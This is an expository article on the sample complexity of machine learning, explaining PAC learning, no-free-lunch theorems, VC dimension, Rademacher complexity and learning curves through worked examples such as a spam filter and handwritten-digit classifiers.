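# Sample complexity and inductive bias complexity: from VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and learning curves to measures of what a task requires

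## Learning from examples: error, sample size and prior assumptions

Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a machine-learning method needs before its predictions on new data reach a chosen accuracy. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions, present before any data arrive, that make a method favour some rules over others. Examples and assumptions can partly replace each other, so a method with strong, correct assumptions needs fewer examples than one with weak assumptions. Statistical learning theory, which dates from the late 1960s, mostly takes the assumptions as given and works out how many examples are enough. Since 2023, a much smaller body of work has instead fixed the training set and estimated how many bits of inductive bias the task still requires, a quantity called inductive bias complexity.

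### The learning problem

Suppose a mail filter reduces every message to 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the sender is in the address book and whether the text contains a link. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, each with a correct label, spam or not spam. The target is the function that gives the correct labels, and a hypothesis is any candidate function from inputs to labels. Messages arrive with some probability distribution over the inputs. The learner, the algorithm that turns examples into a hypothesis, has no access to that distribution. It has only a training set of n independent draws from it, each with its correct label.

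A loss function assigns each prediction a number that measures how wrong it is. Classification usually uses zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training error is the average loss on the n training examples. Test error is the average loss on new messages from the same distribution, which under zero-one loss is the probability of a mistake. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Suppose a filter stores 500 messages with their labels and answers "not spam" to everything else. Its training error is zero. If 30% of mail is spam and new messages rarely repeat a stored combination of features, its test error is close to 30%, and so is the gap. Test error also depends on which messages arrive, so a hypothesis can mislabel half a million possible combinations of features and still have a test error of zero if those combinations never occur.

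A learner's model class, written H, is the set of hypotheses it can output (textbooks often call it the hypothesis class). The largest class for the filter contains every function from the 1,048,576 inputs to the two labels. A far smaller one contains only conjunctions, which are rules such as "spam if the sender is unknown and there is a link and there is no greeting by name". In a conjunction, each of the 20 features must be present, must be absent, or does not matter.

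Restricting a learner to conjunctions is already a bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave a standard definition of bias in 1980, which Gordon and desJardins quote as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. It covers both hard restrictions, such as allowing only conjunctions, and preferences, such as taking the shortest rule that fits. Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) define a learner's inductive bias in logical terms, as a minimal set of assertions that, together with the training data, accounts for its predictions. For candidate elimination, an algorithm that keeps every hypothesis in the class that is consistent with the data, the only assertion needed is that the target is in the class.

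### Probably approximately correct

No learner can guarantee a perfect filter from a random sample, because the sample may miss rare inputs or, with bad luck, be unrepresentative as a whole. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, allowed for both problems in his definition of learnability. A class of Boolean programs is learnable if some algorithm, for every target in the class and every distribution of examples, finds with probability at least 1 − 1/h a program with error of at most 1/h. The algorithm must also run in time polynomial in h, in the number of variables and in the size of the target. Valiant required the error to be one-sided, so the program could miss a small share of the positive examples but could never answer yes where the target answers no. He used the single parameter h for both accuracy and confidence, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise.

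The form now in use has two parameters, ε and δ. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) requires the learner to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with test error of at most ε, counting both false positives and false negatives. This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion, in which δ sets how probable success must be and ε sets how approximate the answer may be. The sample complexity of a learner is the smallest number of examples, n, that meets the criterion for every target in the class and every distribution over inputs. Blumer and colleagues treated this statistical question separately from running time, which they took up afterwards. The separation matters because some classes need few examples but an infeasible amount of computation.

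### No free lunch

The PAC criterion covers every target *in a class*. If any labelling might be the true one, learning fails in a precise sense. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that if errors are counted only on inputs outside the training set, then for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets on which the first does better as targets on which the second does.

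Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give an exact version of the theorem. It holds for any learner, any distribution over a finite set of inputs with two possible labels, and any number of training examples smaller than the number of inputs. The target is random, with each input's probability of label 1 drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Averaged over all such targets and over training sets, the learner's expected zero-one error on inputs outside the training set is exactly 1/2.

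For example, three binary features give 8 inputs and 256 possible labellings. If the training set covers six of the inputs, four labellings still agree with the data, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two inputs, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two labellings, and neither right under the last, so its average error on them is 1/2. In the mail example, a learner could train on 1,048,575 of the inputs and its prediction for the remaining one would still be wrong under one of the two labellings that agree with the data.

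Under Wolpert's theorem, even perverse learning methods do as well as sensible ones on this average. For example, anti-cross-validation, which selects the candidate algorithm with the highest error on data held back from training, ties with cross-validation, which selects the one with the lowest. The tie depends on the loss function, however. Wolpert noted in a working paper that under quadratic loss some algorithms are better than others, even without any assumption about targets.

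Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice, and most of the disagreement concerns the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an older criticism that averaging uniformly amounts to assuming a world in which the labels seen so far carry no information about the rest, so it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally there. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. He argues that performance depends on how well an algorithm is aligned with the targets it encounters, and that knowing real targets are not uniform does not identify the right algorithm. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue on empirical grounds that real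 problems share a great deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it.

These positions disagree less than they seem to, since all of them imply that a learner needs some bias. This need can be shown without averaging over tasks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a textbook theorem about learners whose sample is no larger than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a task on which its expected test error is at least 1/4, while another learner has no error on it. So no learner that relies on data alone can succeed on every task that some learner can solve.

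### A bound for finite classes

Suppose the learner has a bias in that it correctly assumes the target lies in a finite class H, and it outputs some hypothesis in H with zero training error. We can derive a sufficient number of examples in five steps.

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its test error is above ε. One particular bad hypothesis labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
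2. The examples are independent, so that bad hypothesis gets all n of them right with probability below (1 − ε)^n.
3. The learner can go wrong only if at least one bad hypothesis fits the whole training set. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability of failure is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n.
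4. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εn).
5. Requiring that to be no more than δ, and taking logarithms, gives

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The calculation does not depend on the distribution or on which target is being learned, so the result meets the PAC criterion. The result depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm.

For the mail filter, let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Each of the 20 features has three possible roles in a conjunction, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is 21.97 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the bound is (21.97 + 3.00)/0.1 = 249.7, which means about 250 labelled messages are enough to choose among the conjunctions.

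Finding a rule that fits is also easy. A special case of an algorithm from Valiant starts with all 40 conditions (each feature present, each feature absent) and removes those that any spam message violates. If the true rule is a conjunction, the rule formed by the remaining conditions never flags a legitimate message. Valiant's counting lemma shows that about 1,720 spam messages are enough for this procedure when error and failure probability are both set to 0.05. The union-bound formula gives 500 at the same settings, so two valid proofs about the same easy problem can differ by a factor of more than three.

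The class of all Boolean functions has 2^1,048,576 members. The natural logarithm of that number is about 726,817, which raises the bound to roughly 7.3 million examples, although only 1,048,576 distinct inputs exist. The bound is loose here too. If all inputs are equally likely, a filter that memorises its mail and gets every unseen combination wrong reaches 10% test error after about 2.4 million messages, because by then it has seen nine-tenths of the inputs. It can only memorise, because the class gives it no way to generalise to combinations it hasn't seen.

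A class can require few examples and still be impractical to learn, and Valiant pointed to cryptography for evidence. For one output bit of a cipher with a 128-bit key, there are 2^128 hypotheses, one per key, and the bound at the same ε and δ is only about 920 examples. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation finds a key, or any other program, that predicts the bit well.

The formula also assumes that H contains a perfect hypothesis. When labels are noisy, or the true rule is only roughly a conjunction, the learner can pick the hypothesis with the fewest training errors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a bound for that case: the expected test error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in H by at most √(ln|H|/(2n)). For conjunctions, keeping this excess within 0.1 takes about 1,100 examples. The number of examples needed now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

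The difference in error measures explains little of why such guarantees can hold when all learners tie on average. Part of the literature points to this difference, since Wolpert leaves out inputs already seen and the PAC criterion includes them. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that, for m equally likely binary features, the two measures differ in expectation by at most n·2^(−m), which is about 0.0002 for n = 250 messages and m = 20 features.

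Suppose every input to the mail filter has a random label, and the learner draws 250 different inputs. The chance that any of the 3.5 billion conjunctions fits them all is below 10^(−65). The learner will therefore almost certainly find no hypothesis with zero training error, which shows that its assumption is false. If one does fit, its test error is still about 50%. The PAC guarantee limits how often a bad rule fits the training data. It does not give the probability that a rule which *has* fit the data is bad, because that depends on which targets were likely to begin with. Wolpert objects to learning-theory bounds for this reason. They hold the unknown target fixed and average over training sets, even though the training set is what the learner knows. The objection is right about the limits of what the bounds mean, but the bounds are still true.

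### What an assumption saves

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, halving the class, whatever its size, reduces the number of examples needed by ln 2/ε. This is about 7 examples at ε = 0.1 and about 69 at ε = 0.01. Each halving corresponds to one bit of prior information, the unit the later work uses to measure inductive bias.

Each halving of the class adds to the savings. If the filter's designer knows that at most three features matter, the class shrinks from 3.5 billion conjunctions to 9,921. That is a little over 18 halvings, and it lowers the bound from 250 examples to 122. Going from all Boolean functions to conjunctions takes 1,048,544 halvings and lowers the bound from 7.3 million examples to 250.

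All this holds only if the class contains the true rule. If the true rule needs four features, and every three-feature rule mislabels at least 15% of the mail, no amount of data brings the test error down to 10%. The formula does not account for this, because halving the class lowers the bound by the same amount whether or not the true rule is in the discarded half.

Preferring short rules can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, much as restricting it to short rules would. Fewer than 2^(b+1) hypotheses have a description of b bits or less, so a learner that finds a fitting rule that short needs about 7b examples, plus a few dozen, at ε = 0.1, however many longer rules it could have expressed. The rule must therefore be much shorter than the list of labels it explains. Learners that reliably find such rules are called Occam algorithms, and Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence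 of Occam algorithms*, credits Blumer and colleagues with proving that any class these algorithms can learn is PAC learnable. Counting hypotheses doesn't work for an infinite class, such as the class of filters that weigh real-valued features, so the bound needs another measure of size in place of the logarithm.

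## 1968 to 2002: bounding error by the capacity of the model class

A mail filter might flag a message when its real-valued score exceeds a threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, so the finite-class bound does not apply, even though the class is very simple. But if the n training messages are sorted by score, each threshold splits the list at one point, so thresholds can produce only n + 1 of the 2^n possible labellings.

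In 1968 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis announced a theory based on counting labellings instead of hypotheses, and they published it in full in 1971. They were studying a question from probability theory, which was when the observed frequencies of a whole family of events approach the true probabilities all at once. In the 1980s Blumer and colleagues applied their result to Valiant's PAC criterion.

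### Growth function, shattering and VC dimension

The growth function of a class H, written Π(n), is the largest number of different labellings that members of H can give to any n inputs, and is at most 2^n. H shatters a set of inputs if it can label that set in every possible way. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, written V here, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, and is infinite if H shatters sets of every size. It is the oldest of several measures of a class's capacity, meaning how many different labellings the class can fit.

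The definition requires only one shattered set of size V, however unusual its points, so proving that V is less than some number k means showing that the class shatters no set of k points.

In the class of intervals on a line, each interval labels the points inside it positive and the rest negative. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters any two points. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so V = 2. The growth function is n(n + 1)/2 + 1, because an interval contains either a run of neighbouring points, of which there are n(n + 1)/2, or no points at all. For ten points, that gives 56 of the 1,024 possible labellings.

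A straight-line classifier in the plane labels every point on one side of a line positive and every point on the other side negative. Three points that are not on one line can be labelled in all eight ways, since a line can separate any one of them from the other two or leave all three on the same side. No four points can be labelled in all sixteen ways. If one lies in the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. So V = 3. With d features, linear classifiers have V = d + 1, and boxes with sides parallel to the axes have V = 2d.

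In these examples V roughly matches the number of adjustable parameters, which suggests that V is just a parameter count. A class with a single parameter shows that it isn't. Let a hypothesis call x positive when sin(ωx) is above zero, where ω is the parameter, and take the inputs 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/2^n. For any desired labelling, let b_i be 1 if the i-th input should be negative and 0 if it should be positive, and set

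ω = π(1 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 + … + 2^n·b_n).

Dividing the number in brackets by 2^i shifts its binary digits, so ω times the i-th input is π times a number whose whole part is odd exactly when b_i = 1. The extra 1 at the start guarantees a fractional part, so the sine is never zero. The sine is negative when the whole part is odd and positive when it is even, so every input gets the correct label. For the labels positive, negative, positive, the formula gives ω = 5π, and the sines of 5π/2, 5π/4 and 5π/8 have those signs. The digits of one real number can encode any finite list of labels, so V is infinite.

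The same class cannot produce every labeling of the evenly spaced inputs x, 2x, 3x and 4x. No value of ω labels them positive, positive, negative, positive, in that order. The VC dimension does not reflect this limitation, because it depends only on whether the class can produce every labeling of at least one set of inputs of a given size.

### A gap in the possible growth rates

Up to n = V, the growth function doubles with every added point. The Sauer–Shelah lemma describes what happens afterwards. If V is finite, then

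Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,V),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. For n ≥ V this sum is at most (en/V)^V, a polynomial in n. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published the lemma in 1972, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis had proved it slightly earlier. For V = 3 and 100 points it allows at most 166,751 labellings, out of about 1.3 × 10^30. No class has a growth rate in between: Π(n) is either 2^n for every n or eventually below a polynomial.

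Blumer and colleagues sketch the proof, which is by induction and begins by removing one of the n points. The number of labellings of all n points equals the number of labellings of the other n − 1, plus the number of those that H can extend by labelling the removed point either positive or negative. The labellings that extend both ways can shatter at most V − 1 points, because adding the removed point to any set they shatter gives a larger set that H shatters. So the bound for (n, V) is the bound for (n − 1, V) plus the bound for (n − 1, V − 1), and sums of binomial coefficients satisfy the same recurrence.

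### From labellings to a number of examples

Π(n) cannot directly replace |H| in the union bound, because two hypotheses that agree on all n training inputs can have very different test errors. A labelling of the training inputs therefore does not determine whether a hypothesis is bad. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by introducing a second, imaginary sample. Blumer and colleagues' version of the argument applies to any learner that outputs an interpolating hypothesis from H, meaning one with zero training error, and has four steps.

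1. Suppose some interpolating hypothesis in H has test error above ε. Draw n more examples. As long as n is at least 2/ε, the hypothesis gets εn/2 or more of them wrong with probability above one half. So the probability that such a hypothesis exists is at most twice the probability that some hypothesis makes no mistake on the first n examples and at least εn/2 on the second n.
2. Now hold the 2n examples fixed and shuffle them, so that chance alone decides which land in the first half. On 2n inputs H has at most Π(2n) labellings, so there are at most that many patterns of mistakes to consider.
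3. A pattern with k mistakes has them all in the second half with probability at most 2^(−k), which is at most 2^(−εn/2).
4. By the union bound over patterns, the probability of failure is at most 2·Π(2n)·2^(−εn/2).

If V is finite, the first factor grows polynomially and the last shrinks exponentially, so enough examples make failure as unlikely as one likes. Putting in the Sauer–Shelah bound and solving for the error shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating hypothesis in H has a test error of at most

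(2/n)·(V·log₂(2en/V) + log₂(2/δ)).

Blumer and colleagues also give a cruder but explicit formula for n. Any n at least as large as both (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8V/ε)·log₂(13/ε) is enough. This holds for any distribution and depends on the class only through V, provided the class meets a technical condition that practically every class in use satisfies.

For straight lines in the plane with ε = δ = 0.05, the direct formula gives 3,851 examples, and solving the sharper inequality numerically gives 1,593. A linear classifier that distinguishes two handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images has 784 inputs, so V = 785. The direct formula gives about 1,008,000 examples for this classifier, and the sharper inequality gives about 354,000. Both numbers exceed the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard collection of such images.

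These numbers are worst cases over classes as well as distributions, and a direct argument about one class can give a much smaller bound. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning the concept of a man of "medium build", represented as a rectangle in the plane of height and weight. The learner outputs the smallest rectangle containing all the positive examples, so its mistakes all lie between that rectangle and the true one. They divide this region into four strips along the sides and show that (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples are enough. At the same settings, this is 351 examples, compared with about 2,040 from the general bound for V = 4.

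For finite classes, V is at most log₂|H| and can be far smaller. With d yes-or-no features, there are between 2^(d(d−1)/2) and 2^(d²) linear rules, while V is at most d + 1. The finite-class bound therefore grows with the square of d, and the VC bound only in proportion to d. Which bound is lower for a given d depends on the constants. For a linear mail filter with 20 features, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound is between 1,350 and 2,800 examples and the VC bound is about 4,370. With 100 features, the finite-class bound is at least 34,000 and the VC bound is about 20,500.

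### How many examples are necessary

VC dimension also limits what any learner can do. Blumer and colleagues prove that a class is learnable under the PAC criterion if and only if V is finite, so no learner can learn the sine class, whose V is infinite. For the lower bound, they put equal probability on V points that the class shatters. H contains every labelling of those points, so the no-free-lunch argument applies, and the learner gets half of the unseen points wrong on average. The learner therefore needs at least V·(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ)) examples, about 632 for V = 785 at ε = δ = 0.05. By a separate argument, any nontrivial class requires at least ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples, about 57 at the same ε and δ, which is the larger of the two bounds when V = 3.

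The first of these bounds hardly changes as ε shrinks. In 1989 Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, replaced it with one that grows like V/ε. They give one point in a shattered set of V points probability 1 − 8ε and spread the remaining 8ε over the other V − 1. Most examples then land on the common point and provide no new information. After (V − 1)/(32ε) examples, the learner has probably missed at least half of the rare points, and guessing their labels gives an average error of 2ε. The proof requires ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. For V = 785 and δ = 0.01, the new bound is weaker than the older one at ε = 0.05, but at ε = 0.001 it is 24,500 examples, compared with 768 for the older one.

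That left a factor of log(1/ε) between the known lower and upper bounds on sample size. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether some learner could avoid this extra factor. They already knew that not every learner could, because for some classes a learner that makes an unlucky choice among the interpolating hypotheses needs the extra examples.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled the question. He built on work by Hans Simon, whose learner trains several hypotheses on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Hanneke's learner trains them on heavily overlapping parts, which it picks recursively. The reason a vote helps is that two such hypotheses are rarely wrong together. If the first has a sizeable region of error, then the data that only the second was trained on will include many points from that region, and the second hypothesis, which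 fits those points, is mostly right there. The vote reaches error ε with a number of examples proportional to

(V + ln(1/δ))/ε,

and the lower bounds have the same form, so only the constant can still improve. The constant in the proof is 1,800, which makes the theorem useless as a practical guide. It overtakes the older bound only once ε falls below 10^(−250).

| Bound at ε = δ = 0.05 | V = 3 | V = 785 |
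|---|---|---|
| Blumer and colleagues: no learner succeeds with fewer | 57 | 632 |
| Blumer and colleagues: enough for any interpolating hypothesis, solved numerically | 1,593 | about 354,000 |
| Blumer and colleagues: the same, direct formula | 3,851 | about 1,008,000 |
| Hanneke: enough for the majority vote | about 320,000 | about 28.5 million |

A majority vote over lines is generally not a line. As *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) points out, Hanneke's learner is improper, meaning that its output may lie outside the class H that contains the target. Reaching the optimal rate requires some such freedom, because the bound with the logarithm is the best possible guarantee for learners that must stay inside H. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a standard method from 1996, also reaches the optimal rate. Bagging trains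 each voter on a random resample of the data, and a logarithmic number of resamples is enough.

Like the finite-class bound, these results assume that H contains a perfect hypothesis. When it doesn't, the theory relies on uniform convergence, which means that with enough examples, training error is close to test error for every member of H at once. The member with the lowest training error is then nearly the best in H. Coming within ε of the best member takes a number of examples of order (V + ln(1/δ))/ε². At ε = 0.05, the term in V is 20 times larger than when H contains a perfect hypothesis, ignoring constants. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) confirmed with lower bounds that this increase is unavoidable. Minimising training error is already optimal in this setting, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, so no voting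 is needed to remove the logarithm.

### VC dimension as a measure of inductive bias

In the 1980s, machine-learning researchers mostly described inductive bias in words. *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) proposed a numerical measure, and Haussler returned to the subject in a longer article, *Quantifying Inductive Bias* (1988). For a fixed class of possible targets and a fixed number of observations, an algorithm's numerical bias is the VC dimension of the set of hypotheses it explores. A lower number means a stronger bias.

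The measure covers preferences as well as hard restrictions, because the set depends on the targets and on the amount of data. Haussler's main case is conjunctions such as "colour is red and size is between 5 and 12". With 1,000 attributes, the class of all such conjunctions has a VC dimension of at most 2,000. If the target has only three terms, an algorithm that always finds the shortest conjunction that fits never outputs more than three terms. For conjunctions of k terms on d attributes, Haussler bounds the VC dimension by 4k·log(4k√d), which is about 103 here with logarithms to base 2. The sample-size bound is nearly proportional to the VC dimension, so the preference for short rules cuts it by a factor of almost 20.

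Finding the shortest conjunction is NP-hard, however, because it is equivalent to minimum set cover. Haussler therefore used a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the term that rules out the most remaining negative examples. For a target with p terms and m observations, it uses at most about p·ln m + 1 terms. With three terms and 10,000 observations, that allows 28 terms, and the bound on the numerical bias rises from 103 to about 1,320. The algorithm runs in reasonable time, but its bias is weaker, so it needs more examples.

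VC dimension is a coarser unit than the bits of the finite-class bound. Halving a class always removes one bit but may not change V. For example, thresholds restricted to the positive half of the line still have V = 1. Like ln|H|, V measures only how restrictive a bias is, not whether it suits the task. Haussler's measure is also defined for a learner facing a class of targets, not for a single task, so we cannot use it to determine how much bias a single task requires.

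A class with infinite VC dimension can still be useful if the learner has a suitable preference among its hypotheses. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size works for every target in it. Blumer and colleagues let the sample size grow with the number of intervals in the target. When the target has few intervals, a learner that finds a union of few intervals fitting the data needs few examples.

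### Rademacher complexity

VC bounds must hold for every distribution of inputs, including those concentrated on the most difficult points. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, observed that such bounds often fail to give a reasonable estimate of the sample size needed for a particular distribution. Around 2000, they and several other groups turned to a measure that can be computed from the training inputs.

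Write the two labels as +1 and −1. For each training input x_i, toss a fair coin to get a random label σ_i, also +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of H is

Rad(H) = E_σ [ sup_h (1/n)·(σ_1·h(x_1) + … + σ_n·h(x_n)) ],

where sup_h is the supremum, in effect the largest value, over all h in H, and E_σ is the average over coin tosses. It measures how well the best member of the class matches random labels. For a classifier, the quantity inside the brackets is 1 minus twice the share of random labels it gets wrong. A class with only one hypothesis therefore has Rad = 0, and a class that shatters the training inputs has Rad = 1. If the best member typically gets 30% of the random labels wrong, Rad is 0.4. (Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use 2/n in place of 1/n, which doubles the values, and take the absolute value of the sum.)

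The resulting bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

test error ≤ training error + Rad(H) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Bartlett and Mendelson state the bound with Rad averaged over training sets as well, which makes the last term √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The term above is larger because a learner has only one training set from which to compute Rad.

The proof uses symmetrisation, which Giné and Zinn brought into this area of probability, according to *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (2007). Let G be the largest generalisation gap of any member of H. Replacing one training example changes G by at most 1/n, so, by McDiarmid's inequality, G is unlikely to be far above its average. This produces the √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) term.

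We still have to bound the average of G. As in the VC proof, we replace the test error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of n examples. On average, this cannot make the largest gap smaller. The gap is now a sum of n differences, each between an example's loss in the second sample and its partner's loss in the first. Both partners come from the same distribution, so swapping them flips the sign of their difference without changing the average of the largest gap. We can therefore decide each swap by a coin toss, which multiplies the i-th difference by σ_i. The largest signed sum of differences is at most the largest signed sum over the second sample plus the largest over the first, so the average of G is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. Zero-one loss has half the spread of ±1 labels, so twice the complexity of the losses equals the complexity of H.

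The two kinds of bound are closely related because the VC proof starts in the same way. If H produces K distinct labellings of the training inputs, then Rad(H) ≤ √(2·ln K/n), and the Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds K. Bartlett and Mendelson show that the Rademacher bound is never much worse than the VC bound and can be much better.

The sine class is an extreme case. On the inputs 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it has Rad = 1 for every n. Suppose instead that the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. As ω moves from 0 to 2π, the labelling can change only where some sin(ωx) crosses zero. There are at most about a million such places, so there are at most roughly two million labellings. With 10,000 training examples, Rad is below 0.06, which gives a useful guarantee even though the class has infinite VC dimension.

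More ordinary data can show the same effect. Suppose all the 784-pixel images in a task lie in a ten-dimensional subspace. Linear classifiers can then label them in no more ways than a class with V = 11 could, and Rad reflects this even if no one has identified the subspace.

One can in principle estimate Rad by replacing the labels with coin tosses, finding the member of H that fits them best, and recording how well it fits. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that a single round gives a good estimate when n is large. Finding the best member is a hard optimisation problem for most classes of interest, so they also derive rules that bound the complexity of decision trees, voting schemes and neural networks from the complexity of their parts. One rule is that adding every weighted average of members to a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because no average fits the coin tosses better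 than the best of the members it averages. Koltchinskii and Panchenko report that, in a test by Lozano on choosing among classes of intervals, Rademacher complexity did better than both VC-based penalties and cross-validation.

### Linear predictors of bounded size

The complexity of linear predictors can be worked out by hand. Let H contain the functions h(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most B, and let every training input have length at most R. The outputs are now real numbers, and the definition of Rad applies to them unchanged.

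The sum inside the supremum equals w·s, where s = σ_1·x_1 + … + σ_n·x_n. Among vectors of length at most B, the one that makes w·s largest points in the direction of s and gives B‖s‖. So Rad(H) is (B/n) times the average of ‖s‖. The average of a quantity is at most the square root of the average of its square, so it is enough to know the average of ‖s‖². Expanding the square gives the terms ‖x_i‖², plus cross terms that contain σ_i·σ_j for different i and j. The two coin tosses are independent, so the cross terms average to zero, and the average of ‖s‖² is the sum of the ‖x_i‖², which is at most nR². Hence

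Rad(H) ≤ (B/n)·√(nR²) = BR/√n.

The number of features does not appear. What matters is how long the weight vector may be in relation to the inputs.

Bartlett and Mendelson use margins to get from real-valued outputs to classification errors. The margin on an example is the output times the correct label, so it is positive when the output has the right sign, and large when the output is also far from zero. For a margin γ fixed in advance, their theorem bounds the test error by the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus 4BR/(γ√n), plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For the 60,000 digit images, scaled so that R = 1, with B = 1, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to about 0.17. If every training image has a margin of at least 0.1, the theorem bounds the test error by about 17%.

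The VC bound for V = 785 gives 23% for the same number of images. With a million pixels per image it would be vacuous, because it would allow an error above 100%, while the margin bound would stay at 17%. But the margin bound depends just as strongly on the margin. At γ = 0.01 its complexity term is 1.6, which makes the bound vacuous at any resolution.

### What the supremum costs

Rad(H) depends on a task's inputs but not on its labels, since the coin tosses replace them. Two tasks with the same inputs therefore get the same complexity, even if one has labels that follow a simple rule and the other has labels that are pure noise. Only the training error term in the bound can differ between them. The bound also covers every member of H at once, so the member with the largest gap determines the guarantee even if the learner would never choose it. When a class can fit any labelling of the training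 inputs, Rad is 1 and the bound is vacuous whatever the learner finds. This case later became important for neural networks.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko addressed a related weakness. When H contains a perfect hypothesis, the error of an interpolating hypothesis falls roughly like 1/n, but a supremum over all of H gives a bound that falls only like 1/√n. Their method shrinks the class in rounds. The first round bounds the error using all of H. Each later round measures complexity only over hypotheses whose training error is at most twice the previous bound, which gives a smaller bound. Few rounds are needed, because the number grows like the logarithm of a logarithm. For a class of VC dimension V, the final bound is of order V·ln n/n, which is optimal up to the logarithm.

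This localised version does use the labels, because its supremum includes only hypotheses that fit the training data well. But in a rich class, many of these hypotheses do badly on new data.

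## 1989 to 2026: learning curves, the error seen as data grow

Someone who trains a mail filter with one algorithm on one stream of mail wants to know how fast the error will fall as messages accumulate. A learning curve shows this. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as a learner's test error on one fixed task, averaged over training sets of size n and plotted against n. (Papers on neural networks often use the same name for a plot of error against training time.) To estimate the curve, researchers train on random subsets of several sizes and test each trained model on held-out data.

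A capacity bound is an upper limit on the learning curves of many tasks, so the curve of any one task can lie far below it and have a different shape.

### One task and the worst task

Under the VC bounds, even the best learner has a worst-case error of about V/n. On many individual tasks, though, error falls exponentially as n grows. A small example shows how both can hold.

Suppose a class contains every labelling of 11 points, so its VC dimension V is 11. One point is common, and each of the other ten has the same small probability p. The learner memorises the labels it sees and tosses a coin for any point it has not seen. A given rare point is still unseen after n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected error is 5p(1 − p)^n, ignoring the tiny chance that the common point is also unseen. For any fixed p, this error falls exponentially in n. At p = 0.01 it is 1.8% after 100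 examples and about 0.0002% after 1,000.

If p can change with n, the error is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1.84/n. After 100 examples the hardest task has p near 0.01. After 1,000 the hardest has p near 0.001, and its error is 0.18%, almost a thousand times the error on the p = 0.01 task at that point. The error falls exponentially for any fixed p, but the largest error over all p falls only like 1/n. With V − 1 rare points in place of ten, and n larger than V, this largest error is about (V − 1)/(2en), which has the V/n form of the VC bounds. Devroye and Lugosi noted that the bad distributions in their own lower bounds also change with n.

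In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) built a general theory from the single-task view. They call a class universally learnable at a rate R if some learner has expected error of at most C·R(cn) on every task that the class can fit perfectly. The constants C and c may depend on the task, whereas a VC bound must hold with the same constants for all tasks. They prove that for any class with at least three hypotheses (apart from trivial cases), the best possible rate can only be exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

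Thresholds show the difference between the first two cases. If the inputs are whole numbers, a learner can place its threshold at the smallest positive example it has seen. Let q be the probability of the smallest positive number that occurs in the task. Once that number turns up in training, the learner makes no more mistakes, so its expected error is at most (1 − q)^n. If the inputs are real numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is always a gap between the true threshold and the nearest positive example, and both the gap and the error average about 1/n. Both classes have V = 1. The arbitrarily slow case includes the class of all functions. There is a learner whose error goes to zero on every task in that class, but no single rate holds for all of the tasks.

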